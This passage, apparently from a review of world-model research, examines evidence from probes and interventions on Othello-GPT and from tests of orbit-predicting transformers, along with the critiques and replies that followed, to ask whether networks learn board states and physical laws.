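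Each network discussed so far learned a single game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained eight-layer networks on single games, with 20 million sequences, and on mixtures of games, with 40 million. Researchers can use the mixed networks to test whether a probe or an edit that works for one game also works for another, which would be a sign that the games share an internal representation of the board.

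A board is a model of the state, and the rules are a separate matter. Cao and colleagues looked for the rules by giving the network trained on random games sequences with an illegal move in them. They distinguished moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell all three from legal moves. The researchers also looked for a sign of illegal moves that required no labelled examples, using the distance between the activations $z$ at successive moves:

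$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert.$$

After an illegal move, these distances tended to be shorter than usual. A score based on this change ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 76% for moves that trapped nothing and 60% for moves onto occupied squares. Using features from a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%.

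This is modest evidence that the network represents the rules. No training game contained an illegal move, so the shorter distances could be a response to any unfamiliar sequence. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations in these ways would make the network break a rule. They found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. This probability may be spread over many squares, so the network's top choice can still be legal almost every time.

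### How much an intervention can prove

The edits support the claim that Othello-GPT carries out an algorithm that keeps a board and reads the legal moves from it. Causal abstraction is one way to make such claims precise. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they regard as reasonable, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the map can be any function. A match found without restricting the map is therefore no evidence about how the network works.

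In the lookup table for the game with two columns, the map can supply all the information about the board. The table has one unit for each history. The history LR (a disc on the left, then one on the right) activates its unit, and the table lists both columns as legal. Suppose the map labels this unit "one disc in each column" and the unit for LL "two discs on the left". To edit the board from the first position to the second, we switch off the unit for LR and switch on the one for LL. The table then lists only the right column, as the algorithm predicts. Every edit of this kind will succeed, although the table never computes a board, because we supplied the boards when we labelled the units.

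This map is linear, like the one for the tic-tac-toe table, so requiring a linear map is not enough when a network has as many units as there are cases. The Othello result is more convincing because the same small map has to work for a vast number of games. Nanda and colleagues' probe has 98,304 weights, 512 for each of the three possible contents of each square, and they tested it on games they had not used to fit it. The amount they added to each activation to change a square was also the same in every game, so they couldn't tailor the edit to each game to get the right answer.

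Testing boards that no game can reach is a further safeguard. The lookup table has no unit to switch on for such a board, so the labels don't help. In Othello-GPT, the researchers could combine the squares in new ways, and the network usually predicted moves that were legal on the resulting board. Comparison with an untrained network also helps, for the same reason as with probes.

None of these restrictions sets an exact limit on how complex a map may be. Researchers usually require it to be linear because they assume that networks represent features as directions in their activations. Sutter and colleagues point out that without this requirement, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. But in 2022, anyone who strictly required a linear map would have concluded that the Othello network did not represent the board. A linear map succeeded the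 following year, but only because the researchers had chosen different variables.

Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from physics. Suppose a neuron in a network that computes gravity represents the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is then non-linear in distance but linear in distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law. Whether a map is simple therefore depends partly on which quantities the researcher regards as natural. An intervention can still give good evidence, but only together with an assumption about how networks store information, and that assumption needs its own support.

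### From a represented board to understanding

Some philosophers think these experiments are relevant to whether language models understand anything. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it represents facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. They regard Othello-GPT as a clear example of state-of-the-world understanding, because it updates its representation of the board as the game proceeds.

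They give three reasons for taking the board seriously as a representation. A linear probe can read it, its internal arrangement resembles a real board, and editing it changes the network's moves. For the second reason, they plotted the directions the probes found for each square and saw that neighbouring squares tended to lie close together. But they acknowledge that a weaker version of this pattern also appeared in an untrained network, and they did not test whether the network uses the pattern. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the edits.

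Beckmann and Queloz caution that success in Othello, a closed game in which nothing is hidden, does not guarantee that a language model can keep track of the wider world. They also see the end-game results as a sign that a network may use an internal model in some situations and a shortcut in others. They think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand, because a single model can contain both kinds of mechanism.

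An anonymous reviewer took the opposing view and compared Othello-GPT to a climate model. Such a model calculates how air moves without having any variable for a jet stream, a fast, narrow current of wind high in the atmosphere. An expert could still locate jet streams in its output, but nobody would say that the model understands them. The reviewer argued that finding a board in Othello-GPT is no better a reason to say that the network understands Othello.

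Beckmann and Queloz reply with their three reasons, but the causal one does not clearly distinguish Othello-GPT from a climate model. If someone changed the simulated winds that make up a jet stream, the simulated weather would change too. The sceptic can therefore accept all the results of the edits and still deny that the network understands anything. But a climate model is still a model of the atmosphere, whether or not it understands jet streams. The comparison is an objection to calling Othello-GPT's abilities "understanding", not to the narrower claim that the network has a model of the board and uses it to predict legal moves.

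## Planetary orbits: a test by adaptation and its critics

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, so the network uses that representation to predict legal moves, the only task it was trained on. But a good model of a domain should also help with new tasks. Kepler's ellipses accurately predicted the planets' positions but little else, whereas Newton's laws also gave the forces on the planets and applied to falling objects on Earth.

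Keyon Vafa, who also led the study of the Manhattan taxi networks, built a test on this comparison with Chang and colleagues in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A foundation model is a network that researchers train on a large dataset and then adapt to other tasks. The team trained one to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Unlike an ordinary probe, their method, the inductive bias probe, changes the network. They fine-tune it on a few examples of a new task and study its predictions for other inputs.

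The idea comes from the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on cases outside its training data, so a learner that does better than average on some kinds of function must do worse on others. If training has given a network a model of its domain, the network should be better at learning functions that depend on the domain's state.

### Random labels in a corridor

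Suppose an agent starts at the first position in a corridor and at each step moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put (S). The histories RL and SS end at position 1, and RS and SR end at position 2. We create a task by flipping a coin to assign each position a label, 0 or 1, and giving every history the label of the position where it ends. We then fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on some other labelled histories and have it label these four. We repeat the whole process with new coin flips.

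No single answer is correct if the examples don't cover a position. What matters is which histories get the same answer as each other. Vafa and colleagues use two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different states}).$$

R-IB is high if the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. A perfect network would score 1 on R-IB but only one half on D-IB, because two coin flips match half the time. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Here, that means replacing R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1 and doubling D-IB.

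The table shows the answers of three imaginary networks to RL, SS, RS and SR, in that order, with the rescaled scores.

| Answers depend on | Round 1 (labels 0, 0) | Round 2 (labels 0, 1) | Round 3 (labels 1, 0) | Round 4 (labels 1, 1) | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the last move was S | 0000 | 1001 | 0110 | 1111 | 0 | 0.5 |
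| Nothing in the history | 0000 | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |

A network that guessed at random for each history would average 0 for R-IB and 1 for D-IB, so a high score on either measure means little without a high score on the other.

### Corridor and Othello scores

The real corridor test used up to five positions and histories of up to 100 moves. For each domain, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset. For Othello they used 210 openings that all fill the same ten squares, so a network couldn't do well just by noticing that two openings contained the same moves.

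They compared transformers with several recurrent designs, which carry a running summary through the sequence. After training, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time in the corridor and at least 99.2% in Othello. The table gives the inductive bias scores for three designs. "Untrained" means fine-tuning started from random parameters.

| Network | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
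|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (recurrent), untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Simple recurrent, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Simple recurrent, trained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

In the corridor, training raised R-IB for every design, but the trained transformer still scored well below 1. In Othello, training the transformer on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so by this measure it had a better grasp of the board before training.

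That is hard to believe, because the same training helped with new tasks about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers to say whether black or white had more discs, the earlier training raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. It also raised accuracy on two tasks about where the black discs were. The probe's random labels may be part of the problem. They are unrelated to how similar two boards are, but a network that represents a board square by square will tend to give the same answer for boards that differ by one disc, which lowers its D-IB.

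The researchers report that networks with better probe scores did better on the new tasks. They combined the two scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and gave its correlations with accuracy on the three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Calculating the correlations from the scores in their tables gives the same figures, but negative, which would mean that networks with higher ratios did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained simple recurrent network, whose D-IB of 0.99 gives it a very large ratio. But the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone, so these results don't support using the ratio to predict how well a network will adapt.

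Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states with the same legal next moves, instead of generalising by state. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the Othello board, it often got discs wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. The trained transformer also distinguished less between boards that shared their legal moves (a D-IB of 0.458) than between boards that didn't (0.625). All five designs showed this difference in both domains.

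This makes sense for networks that learned only to predict legal moves, but a simpler mechanism could produce the same difference. In a five-position corridor, the three middle positions share the same legal moves, but they are also close together, 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs with different legal moves. A network that gave nearby positions similar answers would seem to group them by legal moves even if it ignored which moves were legal. The incorrectly drawn boards are better evidence, because similarity alone would not keep the legal moves exactly right.

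### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' small pull on one another. They recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped moving.

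In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a program given the true state as input. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

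They then tested gravity directly. The force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. The team fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, mainly on 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. This method searches through combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sines for a short expression that fits. The researchers ran the search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

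$$F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)).$$

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network with a single set of parameters produced all the predictions. The formulas more likely changed because no short expression fitted well. No planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if $m_1$ is the planet's mass, the second formula is practically a constant and the search had found almost no pattern.

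The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so the positions contain almost no information about it. The oracle was given the masses, while the network had only two labelled points from each test system to infer them from.

Two further tests largely avoid this problem. In one, the team fine-tuned the network on 1% of the points from the orbits of the solar system's eight planets. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. The predicted forces were still poor. In the other, they trained a new network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and the masses affect the orbits. The search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, although the force does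 weaken with distance.

The team also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in five orbits and a few numbers to continue, with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and other models have since overtaken these three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says his team was asking whether AI systems have moved from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they are capable of it.

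### The first reply: coordinates and memory

Two groups replied in February 2026 with different explanations for the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how the original network's data was encoded. Each bin's token started as a random list of numbers, so the network began with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. A linear probe on the trained network's token representations recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these representations looked like four fuzzy clouds.

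They studied the problem further with simple waves in one dimension. With $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the error in the recovered coordinate followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

According to this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions less precise.

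Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up when a network used its own predictions as input, and in some predicted orbits the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With suitable settings, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

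But a poor map at the input can't be the whole explanation. The original network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have been able to use the position information. Liu and colleagues also found that fixing the coordinates did not produce Newton's model until they restricted how much of the planet's earlier path the network could use.

In a network given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. In a network given only the last two positions, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Between these two lengths, networks became steadily more Keplerian as they were given more positions.

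Simple mechanics suggests why a short memory has this effect. If $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time step, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that can see only two positions has to supply this last term to predict well.

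But the formula also makes the discovery of force less impressive. Subtracting the straight-line terms from an accurate prediction leaves roughly the force multiplied by a constant. A linear probe can therefore recover the two components of the force from any activations that contain the prediction and the last two positions, even if the network never computed the force as a separate step. The size of the force is a better test, because it isn't a linear function of these quantities. The star's mass was also the same in every simulation, so the results don't show that the network had learned how force depends on mass.

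### The second reply: fine-tuning as damage

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original training method had worked and that the test destroyed the evidence. Fine-tuning changes parameters throughout a network, so it may overwrite the knowledge it is meant to measure. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze its parameters, and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They then compared methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

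| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Full fine-tuning changed the activations in the deeper layers almost completely, and individual neurons there then tracked speed and distance from the star less closely. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

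Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow data. In their fine-tuning set, every star had the mass of the Sun and most forces had a size close to 1. This explanation fits the test on our own planets, most of which have nearly circular orbits. The scaled force on such a planet stays close to its maximum of 1, so distance hardly affects the labels, and fine-tuning doesn't train the network to preserve information about it. But Vafa and colleagues got their meaningless force laws by fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied stars and orbits, so narrow data can't explain those laws.

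The replication also used a higher learning rate for fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues list 0.001, five times the 0.0002 that the original team chose after trying a range of values, none higher than 0.0005. A higher rate means larger steps, which are more likely to damage what a network has learned. But fine-tuning does not always cause such damage. In two simulations of gas in and around stars, Internò and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did nearly as well as the frozen probe.

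The length of fine-tuning made little difference in Othello. After 10 steps the transformer scored 0.775 for R-IB and 0.585 for D-IB, and after 500 steps it scored 0.714 and 0.629. If fine-tuning had gradually erased a strong preference for the board state, the scores should have started high and then fallen.

A third gas simulation, of a supernova, shows the opposite danger. The networks had not learned to predict the explosion, so the frozen probe recovered almost no information about its energy (a correlation of about 0.2). Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network something new. A researcher who saw only the 0.71 might have credited the original training.

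The frozen probe's own result has weaknesses, too. The controls for the orbit test did not include an untrained network, although random layers alone can make information easier for a probe to read. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave a best formula of $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term. Internò and colleagues treat the first part as Newton's law, although it contains neither mass, and the rest as noise. But the simplest formula they found was

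$$F \approx \frac{1}{1/r + 1.16},$$

which makes the force *increase* with distance.

The two teams are also partly answering different questions. A frozen probe tests whether someone can extract the force from the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses Newton's state when it learns something new. They treat fine-tuning as part of the behaviour under study because it is how people adapt foundation models. Both teams could be right, since the force may be readable from the activations even if fine-tuning fails to use it. That would disappoint anyone who hoped that training on orbits would make other physics problems easier.

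### Newton or Kepler?

Even a perfect frozen-probe experiment would not show which model the network had. The correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues offer as evidence of Newton's law corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83. Liu and colleagues got about 0.9 for force from the network that they call Keplerian. The datasets and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a network that fits ellipses could clearly produce a correlation as high as 0.91.

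This happens because the two descriptions contain much the same information. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, with units in which $GM = 1$, a planet at distance $r$ moving at speed $v$ follows an ellipse whose longer half-axis $a$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - v^2.$$

At distance 1, $a$ is 1 if the speed is 1 and about 1.8 if the speed is 1.2. The planet's position and velocity also determine the rest of the ellipse, and you can calculate the force from the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Probes for either description will therefore have some success in a network that uses the other.

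Description length doesn't clearly favour Newton either. Apart from the direction of travel, Kepler's description of an orbit takes four numbers: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's starting point on it. Newton's also takes four, two for the starting position and two for the velocity. Each also needs a short set of rules. With Kepler's rules, one can calculate a position years ahead without working through the time in between, while a step-by-step simulation of Newton's law accumulates errors.

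In Liu and colleagues' tests, networks with longer memories made better long-range predictions. The researchers suggest that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points. They still describe Kepler's approach as "effectively memorizing the training distribution", and the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* calls Newton's model the "veridical" one. "Memorizing" seems unfair, because an ellipse with the right timing is a compact and accurate model of a single planet's orbit, and it works for orbits that weren't in the training data.

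So a domain can have more than one compressed model, and the argument from unseen cases can't establish which one a network has learned. The two models would make different predictions if planets pulled noticeably on one another or if the star lost mass. None of the training simulations in these studies included such cases, so Newton's model gained no advantage in training from being able to handle them. Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that a Newtonian network would cope better with radically unfamiliar situations.

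Sometimes a false law fits the data just as well as the true one. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a centre at distance 1 and speed 1. A force that weakens with the square of the distance and a force that grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring, both produce exactly this motion. Even a perfect recording of any length can't show which law is at work. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would show this, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu prove that, under their assumptions, a learner can recover the law if and only if some available experiment separates every pair of candidates.

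This kind of ambiguity does not explain what went wrong in the orbit experiments. The simulations contained ellipses of many sizes and shapes, and a spring-like force would put the star at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus. The data were enough to reject the false law, but they gave no reason to prefer Newton's account of a single orbit to Kepler's.

The preference then has to come from the network's design or its training. Limiting a network to two past positions in effect builds in the assumption that older ones don't matter, which is a substantial part of Newton's theory. In Freeborn's own experiment, a system with an ellipse and Kepler's rule for timing built in produced an accurate model of Mars's orbit. He similarly acknowledges that these assumptions arguably gave the system some of Kepler's insight in advance, though he thinks a more powerful system might manage without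 them.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested other ways to supply physical knowledge, using a setting close to the original team's two-body version. They kept the coordinate bins and next-token prediction, but also trained the network to predict quantities such as angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the network's forecasts, even though the extra output was not used to make them. The researchers warn that making a physical quantity easier to read does not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

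That warning applies to both replies, because both rely on probes. Neither team changed the network's representation of the force or ellipse to see whether the predicted path would change too. Researchers have run such causal tests on a simpler system, an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. A summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes four criteria for identifying a network's method, two based on correlations and two on causal tests. By these criteria, transformers trained on oscillators use the matrix exponential, a standard method that multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed table of numbers to get the next ones.
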